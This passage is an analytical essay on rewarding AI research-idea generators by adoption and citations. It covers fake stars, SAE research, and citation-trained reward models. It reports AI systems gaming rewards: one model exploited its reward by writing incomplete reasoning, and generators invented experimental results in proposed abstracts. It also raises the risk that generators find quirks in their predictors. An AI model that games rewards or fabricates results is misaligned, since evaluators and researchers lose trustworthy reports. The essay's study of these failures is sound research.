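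Over five years, there were about 260 citing papers for every 100 that used or extended a model, so counting every citing paper as an adopter would have overestimated adoption by 160%. The uncorrected labels would have overestimated adoption by only 22%, but for papers that extended a model, the overestimate would have been 124%. A developer who wants to reward this deeper reuse would need to check the labels carefully.

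The method also misses some real use. If authors cite a model in their introduction and later run it without citing it again, the classifier registers only a background mention.

### Fake stars, automatic downloads and lost records

People can buy GitHub stars, as they can buy citations. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else. They also searched for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more repositories, with at least half of the group starring each repository within 30 days.

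The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Some were on popular repositories whose owners had probably not bought them, since fake accounts may star well-known projects to look genuine. He and colleagues therefore kept only the 18,617 repositories with a sudden spike of suspicious stars that made up a substantial share of their total.

These patterns can't prove that any particular star is fake, but GitHub had already removed many of the suspected repositories. About 90% of the 18,617 no longer existed, compared with 5% of a random sample. Most of them seem to have spread malware, which has little to do with research. But among the surviving repositories that He and colleagues inspected, AI was the largest category after spam, and many of the AI repositories belonged to academic papers.

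Fake stars rarely came with real use. The suspected repositories were linked to 738 software packages, and 70% of these had no other package depending on them. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months the association with fake stars became negative. Counting imports instead of stars would therefore remove much of the benefit of buying stars, at least until sellers began to fake imports too.

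Download counts can be badly inflated without any dishonesty. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Hugging Face counts any request to the server that hosts a model's files as a download. If a company's automated tests fetch a model 100 times a day, they add 3,000 downloads in a month. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) limits this inflation by counting one download per user per day, which would reduce the 3,000 to about 30. It also limits it by dropping models with fewer than 200 total downloads. *The ATOM Report* also counts derivatives, which are new models whose creators name an existing model as their starting point. Derivatives are better evidence of reuse because making one requires training or modifying a model.

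Records of reuse can also disappear. Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code and ranked methods by their benchmark scores, was the most convenient source of data about which methods researchers compared. Meta closed it on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. An archive survives, but the live rankings and the interface for downloading data are gone. The closure also affects research on reuse, because Zhou and colleagues had used the site to find code that papers didn't link to.

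Niels Rogge of Hugging Face has since been rebuilding the service with AI agents that read papers and extract the results, which he checks himself. A reward model trained on the old archive would have no information about methods introduced after mid-2025, while one trained on the new rankings would depend partly on how accurately the agents read papers.

### Why use might be a better test

A method that doesn't work tends to lose its users, because they often discover the problem the same day they install it. People who cite a false finding may never discover the mistake. Each new user also tests the method on different data and so gets their own evidence, which should make it easier to break an informational cascade, where people adopt a method because others have.

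This argument supports continued use as a signal more than first use. Suppose that 1,000 researchers download each of two packages, and that one works for 800 of them and the other for 200. If people keep only what works, six months later the better package will have four times as many projects importing it, though both have 1,000 downloads. Total stars and downloads don't fall when people give up on a package, so a developer should prefer a signal that does, such as the number of active projects that still depend on it.

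Even continued use depends on much besides quality. In the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, models with many downloads had longer documentation and more code examples. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a classifier could pick the popular one 86% of the time using features such as documentation, file counts and model size, without testing how well either model worked. The comparison was fairly easy because it left out models of middling popularity. Good documentation is valuable, but an AI system could write it as easily for a poor method as for a good one.

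If a popular library applies a method by default, everyone who runs the library adds to the method's apparent adoption, including people who never chose it. Lock-in has a similar effect, because replacing a method may mean rewriting code and repeating old comparisons. *Economies of Open Intelligence* offers a partial remedy with a count limited to downloads from a model's first year, so habitual use of an old model doesn't keep adding to its count.

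Adoption also depends on cost. Trišović and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while about three quarters of new models were larger than that. In every field, scientists typically used models that were at least three years old. These choices may have been reasonable, since small models are cheap to run and may be good enough. But an adoption reward would give the most credit to methods that people can afford and already know how to use, and an excellent method that needs a large computing cluster could score poorly because it has few users.

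The most serious gap in adoption metrics is that they miss work that leaves nothing to install, such as threat models, philosophical arguments, proofs, negative results and warnings. If a warning persuades people to abandon a flawed tool, its success appears only as a fall in the tool's usage. To credit the warning, a reward system would have to work out what caused the fall, which is much harder than counting imports. This matters a great deal for alignment research, because a warning that a safety method doesn't work may be more valuable than another version of the method.

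### The rise and partial fall of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show how these strengths and weaknesses play out in alignment research. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which are hard for people to interpret. As *Methodological disaster zone* explains, an SAE converts a list x into a larger list h in which nearly every entry is zero, and then uses h to rebuild the original:

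x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern of activations, or feature, that the SAE has learned, and each h is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training optimizes the SAE only to rebuild x accurately with few active features. Researchers hoped that each feature would match one concept, such as deception, but training doesn't test whether a feature matches a concept the model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts.

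Two teams introduced sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023, and the method spread quickly. agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes much of this to researcher Neel Nanda's charisma and the many young people he mentored. Anthropic also attracted attention with a version of Claude that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened one feature. If this account is right, early adoption partly reflected personal influence and a memorable demonstration.

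Evidence about the practical value of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came later. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that few researchers had published negative results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe repeatedly finding promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a team that includes Nanda, reported similar problems on the Alignment Forum. They trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from a model's activations and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). They expected classifiers that used only a few SAE features to perform better on unfamiliar data, because these would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

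A simple linear classifier on the raw activations ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even on unfamiliar data. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifiers with five or more features did slightly worse, and they lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data. Because of these results and other groups' failures on other tasks, the team gave SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested somewhat too much in it.

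The team did find one use for SAEs. A feature that responded to question marks helped them notice that only the harmless examples in their training data contained questions, so a classifier could have used punctuation as a shortcut. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found such faults with simpler methods.

### What defenders say

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment didn't test what SAEs are for. Even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear classifier when researchers have plenty of labelled examples. He saw more promise in cases where they don't. He and his colleagues had earlier used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any data labelled by gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the result less impressive.

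A member of the DeepMind team answered that they had based the decision on several failed attempts, and that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a major advance. This is a reasonable ground for moving researchers to other work, but it is weaker evidence against uses that nobody has tested properly.

Peng and colleagues (2025) make a related defence in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accept that SAEs may be poor at detecting or changing concepts that researchers can already name, but argue that they are powerful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the idea to images, including a case study in ecology. This defence is plausible but difficult to refute, because discovery is harder to score than classification.

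By late 2026 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had become one tool among several. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as SAE features do, which removes one reason for training an SAE. In November Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

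Researchers are still developing SAEs, though. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a new variant. SAE output is hard to read, which is partly why the company had introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, a month earlier.

### What an adoption reward would have taught

In 2024, a reward based on stars, downloads or use in later papers would probably have taught an AI system to produce new kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) and to train them on more models. There was some reason to do this work, because nobody could know how useful SAEs were until people had built and tried them. But Smith and colleagues later advised researchers to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction, and a reward for adoption would still have encouraged the system to continue.

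In the spring of 2025, a reward based on adoption would have lagged behind the evidence. Existing SAE tools would have kept all their GitHub stars, while the DeepMind report was a forum post with nothing to install. A system choosing between building another SAE variant and carefully testing existing ones would still have earned a higher reward for the variant.

By late 2026, a reward based on recent use might have given more credit to neurons and to tools that produce descriptions in words. That would fit the evidence better, but the system would have learned about the weaknesses of SAEs only after other researchers had found them and changed their methods.

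Users did eventually respond to failure, as supporters of adoption as a reward would expect. But ordinary use alone didn't expose the problem, because an SAE can run without errors and return plausible features that are of little practical help. Researchers had to choose a task with known answers and compare SAEs with a simpler method. A developer could build this into the reward by giving a tool credit only when later researchers test it against a strong alternative and it does better. Such tests are uncommon, so the developer should also reward whoever runs one, whichever method wins. This would reward negative results, which produce nothing for others to download.

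## Models trained to predict citations and to propose ideas they favour

A developer who wants to reward a new idea straight away has to predict its reception. Since 2025 several groups have built models that predict citations, and some have used the predictions to train systems that propose research ideas or to filter the ideas they produce.

### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Hoepner and colleagues tested how much of a paper's text a model needs to predict its citations. They used an existing scientific-language model to convert the text of papers on language processing into lists of numbers, then trained a small network to predict which of two papers had more citations per month. Random guessing would be right half the time.

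| Text the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 66.5% |
| Introduction | 65.5% |
| Experiments and results | 65.1% |
| Conclusion | 64.7% |
| Methodology | 63.4% |
| Related work | 63.1% |
| Research hypothesis only | 61.5% |

The network beat chance by 16.5 percentage points when given the title and abstract, and by 11.5 when given only the hypothesis. Most of its advantage over chance was therefore available from the hypothesis, before any results came in.

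The other five points probably come largely from results. In a separate analysis of ICLR papers, phrases such as "a speedup compared to state-of-the-art systems" raised the predictions of networks that read abstracts, while networks that read only hypotheses relied on the names of methods and topics. But GPT-3.5 extracted the hypotheses, and part of the gap may exist because it dropped useful details. Among ICLR papers, the gap was only about one point (64.8% against 63.6%).

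A proposed idea has no results yet, so a citation predictor used to reward it must either work without results or rely on ones that the idea generator has made up.

*MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) used a similar method with far more data, a graph of nearly three million arXiv papers. Its network took each paper's title, abstract and date as input. For papers from early 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations five years later. If predictions and citations are roughly jointly normal after rescaling, the network would rank the more cited of two random papers higher about 72% of the time. Li and Jacobson didn't adjust for field, so some of this accuracy may come from recognising fields where papers get more citations.

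Training on citations made the predictions much more accurate. On 62,555 papers from early 2024, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with two-year citations, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o without special training. The 5% of papers that the network ranked highest received 36.7% of the citations.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Tong and colleagues trained language models to explain their reasoning before choosing which of two papers was cited more. The model reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, then writes eight separate answers. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the successful answers more likely. About 83% of the 720,341 training pairs came from physics and only 10% from computer science.

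Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7% on a test of 1,000 pairs. GPT-5.4, the best general model in the comparison, scored 81.6%, a difference of 11 pairs that could easily be due to chance. In computer science, GPT-5.4 and two other general models beat the trained model, which scored 83.5% against GPT-5.4's 87.5%. A developer who wants to judge machine-learning papers might therefore do just as well by asking a strong general model.

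These scores are stricter than ordinary accuracy because Tong and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score zero. The smallest model could therefore start at 5.3%, and much of its rise to 61.9% may have come from learning to ignore the order of the papers.

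The test pairs were also easier than random pairs, because Tong and colleagues required a wide citation gap. So the difference between 66.5% in one study and 82.7% in the other is not a good measure of how much better the larger model is.

Recalling how papers were received, rather than predicting it, may also have helped the trained model. When it compared a popular software library from 2018 with another paper, its reasoning included a claim that the library had over 10,000 citations.

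The test on papers from 2025 deals with most of this problem. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 83.1% on 904 pairs, up from 71.7% before training. It also improved from 69.6% to 81.4% on the pairs from September to December, which it can't have seen beforehand because the base model had already been released. But the citation counts date from July 2026, so the test measures early popularity rather than lasting influence.

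Tong and colleagues also checked whether the model had merely learned to recognise famous authors or fashionable topics:

- For the author test, they used 541 pairs in which the same computer-science faculty member had worked on both papers. The papers also came from the same quarter and narrow subject category.
- For the topic test, they used 245 pairs with very similar titles and abstracts, as measured by a separate model.

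Training improved the two models' accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these tests, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test. Author and topic may explain some of the gain on the main test, but evidently not all of it. The controls are incomplete because a professor can write one paper with students and another with a large company, and two papers can be similar overall while only one mentions a fashionable method.

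### Merit or visibility

The predictor also did well on two signals it wasn't trained on. Given two ICLR submissions, the 30-billion-parameter model picked the one with the higher review score 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before the citation training. It picked the paper with more online attention, measured by Altmetric, 86.3% of the time, up from 78.1%.

Both tests used extreme cases. For the ICLR test, Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence. They then compared papers from the top tenth of scores with papers from the bottom tenth. In one pair, the average ratings were 10 and 0.

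On a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom tenths are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. At that distance, 88.5% accuracy requires a correlation of only about 0.44 between the predictor's judgements and the review scores. As a rough estimate, the same correlation would give about 65% accuracy on two random submissions, which is better than the 59% that Hoepner and colleagues achieved on ICLR papers with a network trained directly on review scores.

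The attention test required a difference of at least 96 points. The Scholarly Kitchen reported that each tweet adds a quarter of a point, so 96 points equals 384 tweets.

On an optimistic interpretation, the model has learned something about merit. Good papers may get high review scores, many citations and news coverage for the same reasons, so a model trained on any one of these signals would learn to predict the others. The author and topic tests give this view some support, as does an experiment in which models trained only on computer-science papers also improved in physics and mathematics.

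The transfer could also mean that the model has learned what gets noticed. Reviewers, journalists and citing authors may all be drawn to large models and impressive claims. Some of the model's explanations suggest this. It correctly predicted that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 would have more citations than a paper on extracting structured information from text, and gave "brand power" as one reason.

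Another pair set a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 against a paper with computer-checked proofs. The predictor correctly chose the Kimi report. Tong and colleagues praise it for following the community's interests "rather than overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". That preference is right for predicting citations but would be worrying in a reward for alignment research, where a careful result in a small subfield may be what is needed. These examples are suggestive at best, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what determined its answer.

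I think both interpretations are partly right. A hopeless paper will usually get poor reviews, few citations and little attention, so a model that can spot hopeless papers will do well on all three tests. The attention result counts against a purely optimistic view, because promotion raised attention scores in randomised trials without changing the papers. The signals also aren't interchangeable. Hoepner and colleagues found that some phrases, including "efficient exploration", affected predicted citations and predicted review scores in opposite directions.

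Developers could learn more by testing the predictor on pairs of papers whose signals disagree, such as one with excellent reviews and little attention and another with mediocre reviews and a lot of attention. They could also test it on pairs of studies where only one replicated. If it did no better than chance on the replication pairs, it would have learned little about rigour, however well it predicted reviews.

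### Rewarding an idea by its win rate

Tong and colleagues then used the predictor as a reward model to train a second model, which proposes ideas. The procedure has five steps:

1. The generator reads the title and abstract of a published paper.
2. It writes several follow-up ideas, each in the form of a title and abstract.
3. The predictor compares every idea with every other one and says which would get more citations if both appeared at the same time.
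4. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
5. Training makes ideas with above-average rewards more likely and ideas with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose the published paper describes a probe for detecting deception in a language model, and the generator proposes four follow-ups, which make six pairs to compare. An idea that wins w of its three comparisons gets a reward of w/3. The training procedure then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.37 here.

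| Invented idea | Wins against | Reward | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A general toolkit for training probes | B, C, D | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B. A benchmark of deceptive behaviour | C, D | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C. The same probe on a larger model | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D. A careful repetition of the original study | None | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The generator becomes more likely to write ideas like A and less likely to write ideas like D. If the predictor had instead picked A over B, B over C and C over A, and all three over D, then A, B and C would each have had a reward of 0.67.

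Comparing ideas avoids the difficulty of giving each one an absolute score. But the best of four bad ideas still gets a full reward, and the average reward in a group is always 0.5, so a developer can't use the average to tell whether the generator is improving.

The actual training used 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025 as starting points, with eight ideas per paper compared in all 28 possible pairs. To test the result, Tong and colleagues gave 200 papers to both the trained generator and the original model. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro then voted on which idea in each pair was better. The trained version of a 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the time.

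### What the citation data added

A win rate of 81.5% doesn't mean that citation data produced the whole improvement. Any sensible judge might teach a generator to write clearer and more ambitious proposals. Tong and colleagues therefore trained another copy of the generator with the same predictor before its citation training. The table shows how often each trained generator beat the original model:

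| Starting papers | Citation-trained judge | Judge without citation training |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2025 | 81.5% | 73.0% |
| August to December 2025 | 83.0% | 70.5% |

An unchanged generator would win about 50% of the time. For the earlier papers, the judge without citation training accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points above 50%, and citation training added the other 8.5, about a quarter of the gain. For the later papers, citation training added 12.5 of the 33 points, nearly two fifths. Most of the improvement would therefore have happened without citation data.

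The two trained generators never competed directly, but a standard model of contests gives a rough estimate of how they would compare. It treats each generator's odds of beating the original as a measure of its strength. For the earlier papers, those odds are 4.4 to 1 for the generator with the citation-trained judge and 2.7 to 1 for the other, so the first would be expected to win 4.4/(4.4 + 2.7), or 62%, of direct comparisons. For the later papers the figure is 67%, so the advantage is moderate in both cases.

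The three language models that voted on the ideas were given the same instructions as the predictor in training, to judge which paper would have more citations. The evaluation therefore measures whether other models agree that the ideas would be cited more. Tong and colleagues found that the majority vote was right for 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but this is weaker evidence that the vote is accurate for ideas from a generator trained on the same question.

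The generator could also invent results, because it had to write its abstract as if for a finished paper. In one published example, the trained generator's abstract reports that a new training method recovers more correct answers than existing ones, although nobody had run the experiment. The original model also invented results in its abstract for the same paper, so citation training didn't cause this. But the evidence from Hoepner and colleagues suggests that claims about results raise predicted citations, so this reward might encourage inventing them.

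### Five bands instead of pairs

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to remove invented results and fashionable topics from the reward. They used a language model to extract a research goal and a description of the idea from each of about 100,000 computer-science papers, with instructions to leave out empirical results. They then sorted the papers into five bands by citations per year. A reward model learned to predict the band from the goal and the idea:

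| Band | Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Up to 0.32 | 0 |
| Low | 0.32 to 5 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 |

The bands get wider as citations rise, so a paper needs far more extra citations to move up from "high" than from "low". This makes sense if the aim is to measure quality, because expert grades in the UK's research assessment rose roughly with the logarithm of citations.

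The reward model chose the right band 48.0% of the time, against 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training and about 20% for guessing. It was within one band 90.6% of the time. Its rank correlation with the true bands was 0.76, higher than the 0.62 that Li and Jacobson reported. But Kale and colleagues sampled nearly equal numbers of papers from each band, although very highly cited papers are rare, and including so many extreme cases raises the correlation.

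*ReviewGuard* also uses a graded reward, but to train a model that reviews papers. It divides a paper's citations by 5 and caps the result at 10 to get a target rating. The reward is 10 minus 1.8 times the distance between the model's rating and the target. A paper with 30 citations has a target of 6, so a rating of 8 earns 10 − 1.8 × 2 = 6.4. The cap gives papers with 50 and 150 citations the same target, and the model gets a 4-point bonus for giving a sufficiently high rating to any paper with more than 150.

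Kale and colleagues trained their generator by having it write four ideas for each goal and rewarding those with a higher predicted band. If all four ideas land in the same band, the generator learns nothing from them. The tournament has the opposite weakness, because it always rewards at least one idea, even if the predictor can barely tell the ideas apart.

Three language models then judged whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in the real paper. By majority vote, the share rose from 30.7% for the original model to 51.7% after training. The individual judges disagreed enormously:

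| Judge | Original model | After imitating real ideas | After the citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |

All three judges preferred the final generator, so the direction of the change is fairly reliable. But a fifth or four fifths of its ideas could count as impactful, depending on the judge.

There was also no version of the generator trained with a similar reward model built without citation data, so the improvement can't be attributed to that data in particular. Kale and colleagues observe that the final ideas describe their components and procedures in more detail, and language models may rate ideas higher simply for being detailed.

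Invented results also persisted. In the main example, about detecting fake faces, the final idea claims record performance on two benchmarks, while the original model's idea doesn't. One example doesn't establish a pattern, but removing results from the training data evidently doesn't stop a generator from adding them.

### Two ways to avoid topic cues

Kale and colleagues criticise Tong and colleagues for comparing papers with different research goals. If one paper trains language models and the other studies an obscure database problem, a predictor can do well by recognising the more popular goal. Kale and colleagues' generator writes several ideas for one fixed goal, so it can't raise its reward by moving to a more popular problem.

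This is an advantage during the generator's training. Tong and colleagues tell their generator that it can leave the original paper's task, so it can move towards topics that the predictor scores highly.

The advantage is weaker in training the reward model. Each paper provided its own goal and a single idea, so the training data rarely if ever included two ideas for the same goal with different citation counts. The model could predict the band quite well from the popularity of the goal while learning little about which ideas are good. When it later scored four ideas for one goal, the goal's popularity would cancel out, and the comparison would depend only on the model's less reliable knowledge of which ideas are good.

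A simple test would be to hide the idea and have the reward model predict the band from the goal alone. If accuracy stayed close to 48%, the model's predictions would depend mostly on the goal.

Tong and colleagues have better evidence on this point, since their predictor still improved on pairs of papers with similar topics. Combining the two methods might work best. A developer could find groups of papers with nearly the same goal but different approaches, train a predictor on the citation differences within each group, and keep the goal fixed when the generator proposes ideas.

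### Choosing among ideas without training the generator

Li and Jacobson used their predictor only to select ideas. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an influential older paper and a promising recent one and asked it to combine them into a new proposal. After 32 attempts with different pairs of papers, they kept the proposal the predictor scored highest. In a second version, Claude Haiku 4.5 itself chose both the recent papers and the final proposal. A third version took a single proposal without selection.

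GPT-5.4 compared the results in 300 trials. It preferred the citation-based choice to the unselected proposal in 48% of trials and the unselected one in 36%, with the rest tied. But it preferred Claude's choice to the citation-based one by 62% to 22%.

GPT-5.4 also rated each proposal from 1 to 10 on four criteria. The table shows the average gain over an unselected proposal:

| Criterion | Citation-based selection | Selection by Claude |
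|---|---|---|
| Significance | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Clarity | +0.24 | +0.86 |
| Novelty | +0.01 | +0.69 |
| Technical soundness | −0.06 | +1.10 |

Citation-based selection improved significance and slightly improved clarity, but had no detectable effect on novelty or soundness. This fits the earlier evidence that citations reflect significance better than rigour.

The poor result against Claude's choices is harder to interpret. Claude and GPT-5.4 may have similar preferences because they learned from similar text, even though they come from different companies. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas (2026)* cites evidence that language models reviewing papers give more weight to technical validity and less to novelty than experts do. Technical soundness was also the criterion on which GPT-5.4 most favoured Claude's choices over the citation-based ones. When the citation predictor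 was the judge instead, it preferred its own choices 96% of the time, as expected, because it had selected them for their high scores.

Li and Jacobson used only 32 candidates, partly because they feared that a larger number would include proposals that exploit quirks of the predictor. A generator trained on thousands of comparisons has many more chances to find such quirks.

### Checking ideas against later papers

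Retrospective benchmarks replace the language-model judge with published research. A model proposes ideas using papers from before a cutoff date, and the benchmark checks whether similar papers appeared afterwards and did well. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) applied this to 200 ideas on ten AI topics, including alignment and safety. Half came from a system that searched literature from before June 2023, and half from the system's language model without the search.

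The benchmark matches each idea with similar papers from the next 30 months. Each matching paper gets a score of

0.6 × (citations, scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 (if it appeared at a leading conference)

and the idea receives the highest score among its matches, or zero if it has none. The ideas based on a literature search averaged 0.297, against 0.119 for the others. A language-model judge saw almost no difference, with averages of 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas based on a search, those that the judge considered more novel had lower benchmark scores (a correlation of −0.29), as did those it expected to have more impact (−0.22).

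Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound novel. One vague proposal for a game-theoretic approach to alignment got 8 out of 10 from the judge but matched no later paper. This is a useful warning about evaluations that rely entirely on language models, but the benchmark has serious problems of its own:

- It gives zero to an idea that nobody else pursued, however good the idea is. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity.
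- Ideas on crowded topics have more possible matches, and only the best match counts.
- The language model's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so it may already have read some of the papers that it seemed to anticipate.
- Citations may hardly affect a typical score. The median for ideas based on a search was 0.403, almost exactly what a paper gets for appearing at a leading conference with very few citations on the scaled measure.

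The negative correlation with novelty is weak evidence that the novel ideas were bad, because a benchmark that scores ideas by their resemblance to later papers will give unusual ideas lower scores.

### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Neither trained generator has been tested on whether its ideas work. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of their generator's ideas. Another study suggests that this lack of testing could matter a great deal.

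Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had produced the other 24. The researchers didn't know which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Other experts had already scored the same ideas before anyone tried them:

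| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started clearly ahead of the human ideas, but their scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They ended up slightly behind, though with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. In most cases, the scores before and after were only weakly correlated. Among the AI ideas, those that experts had found more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

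Poor execution is unlikely to explain the drop, because reviewers gave both groups almost identical scores for code quality and for how faithfully the researchers had followed the idea. Si and colleagues found that reviewers considered more factors when they judged finished projects, and noticed weaknesses that were not apparent in the proposals.

The study undermines the evidence for citation-trained generators. If human experts could be this wrong about which ideas would turn out well, language models' votes on unexecuted ideas deserve even less trust. The study doesn't prove that such generators produce bad ideas, because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model that hadn't been trained on citations.

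Results from executed ideas could also provide a better reward. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories (2026)* lists reward models for execution outcomes among the open proposals from Si and colleagues. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation (2026)* takes a step towards this by training a model to predict which of two ideas for the same goal will perform better. In early attempts with reinforcement learning alone, the model exploited the reward and wrote incomplete reasoning, so its developers first trained it on examples of good reasoning. Such a reward still depends on predicting whether an idea works, but not on predicting how people respond to it.

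### An experiment that would settle the matter

The most informative experiment would combine the control used by Tong and colleagues with the method of Si and colleagues. Two copies of a generator would train on the same starting papers, one with a citation-trained judge and the other with the same judge before citation training. Researchers would then carry out randomly chosen ideas from both without knowing which copy produced each one.

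Experts would rate the finished projects for rigour, originality and significance, again without knowing the source. A separate team would repeat the main experiment from each project to check whether the finding replicates. The proposals should contain no claims about results, since those would have to be invented.

Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. If the projects' average ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, detecting a half-point difference with 80% probability would take about 75 projects per generator. At 103 hours each, the 150 projects would need about 15,000 hours of work. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, this would cost around $430,000, including four reviews of each project but not computing or the repeated experiments. AI agents could do much of the work more cheaply, if people checked that the agents had followed the proposals.

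If the ideas from the citation-trained generator did better after execution, it would have learned something useful about research from citations. If they did better only in forecasts of citations, it would mainly have learned to write proposals that look citable. The experiment would still provide little evidence about threat models and conceptual arguments. For those, experts would have to study each full argument long enough to find its mistakes, then compare the two generators on the arguments that hold up.

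## What happens when the measures become targets

Scientists have been judged by citation counts for decades, so their behaviour gives some idea of how an AI system might respond to a citation reward. Goodhart's law covers two kinds of failure. People can fake the measure, for example by arranging citations from papers that didn't use their work. They can also honestly produce more of whatever the measure rewards, even if nobody wanted more of it. Filters and audits can catch some faking, but the second kind of failure is harder to deal with because it breaks no rules.

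### Coerced and traded citations

A journal's impact factor depends on its citations, so editors have a reason to ask authors for more of them. In *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (2012), Wilhite and Fong surveyed American academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business. They counted a request as coercive if the editor asked for more citations to the journal but neither named relevant articles nor said that the manuscript lacked attribution (The Scholarly Kitchen, *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite*, 2012). Of the 6,672 respondents, 40% knew about the practice and half of those had experienced it (The Conversation, *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations*). Respondents named 175 of 832 journals for coercive requests, one of them 49 times (*Coercive Self-Citation*, 2012).

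A journal known for coercing authors into citing it can gain citations without its editors asking. Masip (2012) notes in *Coercive citations in academic journals* that 86% of respondents considered coercion inappropriate, but 57% said they would add superfluous citations before submitting to such a journal.

Fong and Wilhite (2017), in *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, extended the survey to 18 disciplines, and respondents named 612 journals as having coerced citations. About 14% of respondents had experienced coercion by editors, according to *Cite-seeing and reviewing*. The true share could be lower, because only about one in ten people answered the surveys and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* also describes a survey of 220 environmental health researchers, nearly 23% of whom said that reviewers had asked for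 unnecessary citations to the reviewers' own papers. Researchers have to rely on surveys because a coerced citation looks like any other in a database.

Groups of journals that trade citations are easier to detect. *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2020) presents CIDRE, an algorithm that compares the citations between journals with the number expected from their size and research community. CIDRE flagged more than half of the journals that Journal Citation Reports, an annual ranking, suspended for anomalous citations, and it flagged them in the year of suspension or earlier. It also flagged many other groups, but an unusual pattern doesn't prove that the editors had an agreement.

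### Fifty citations for an invented scholar

People can also buy citations, as they can buy GitHub stars. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, searched about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for authors whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in a year. Of the 1,016 they found, 114 had highly irregular citation patterns.

For five suspicious authors, an average of 96% of the citations in their peak years were missing from Scopus, a database that selects the journals it covers, compared with 43% for similar researchers. In 18 of the 50 papers that cited these five authors most, the references to them appeared in the bibliography but nowhere in the text.

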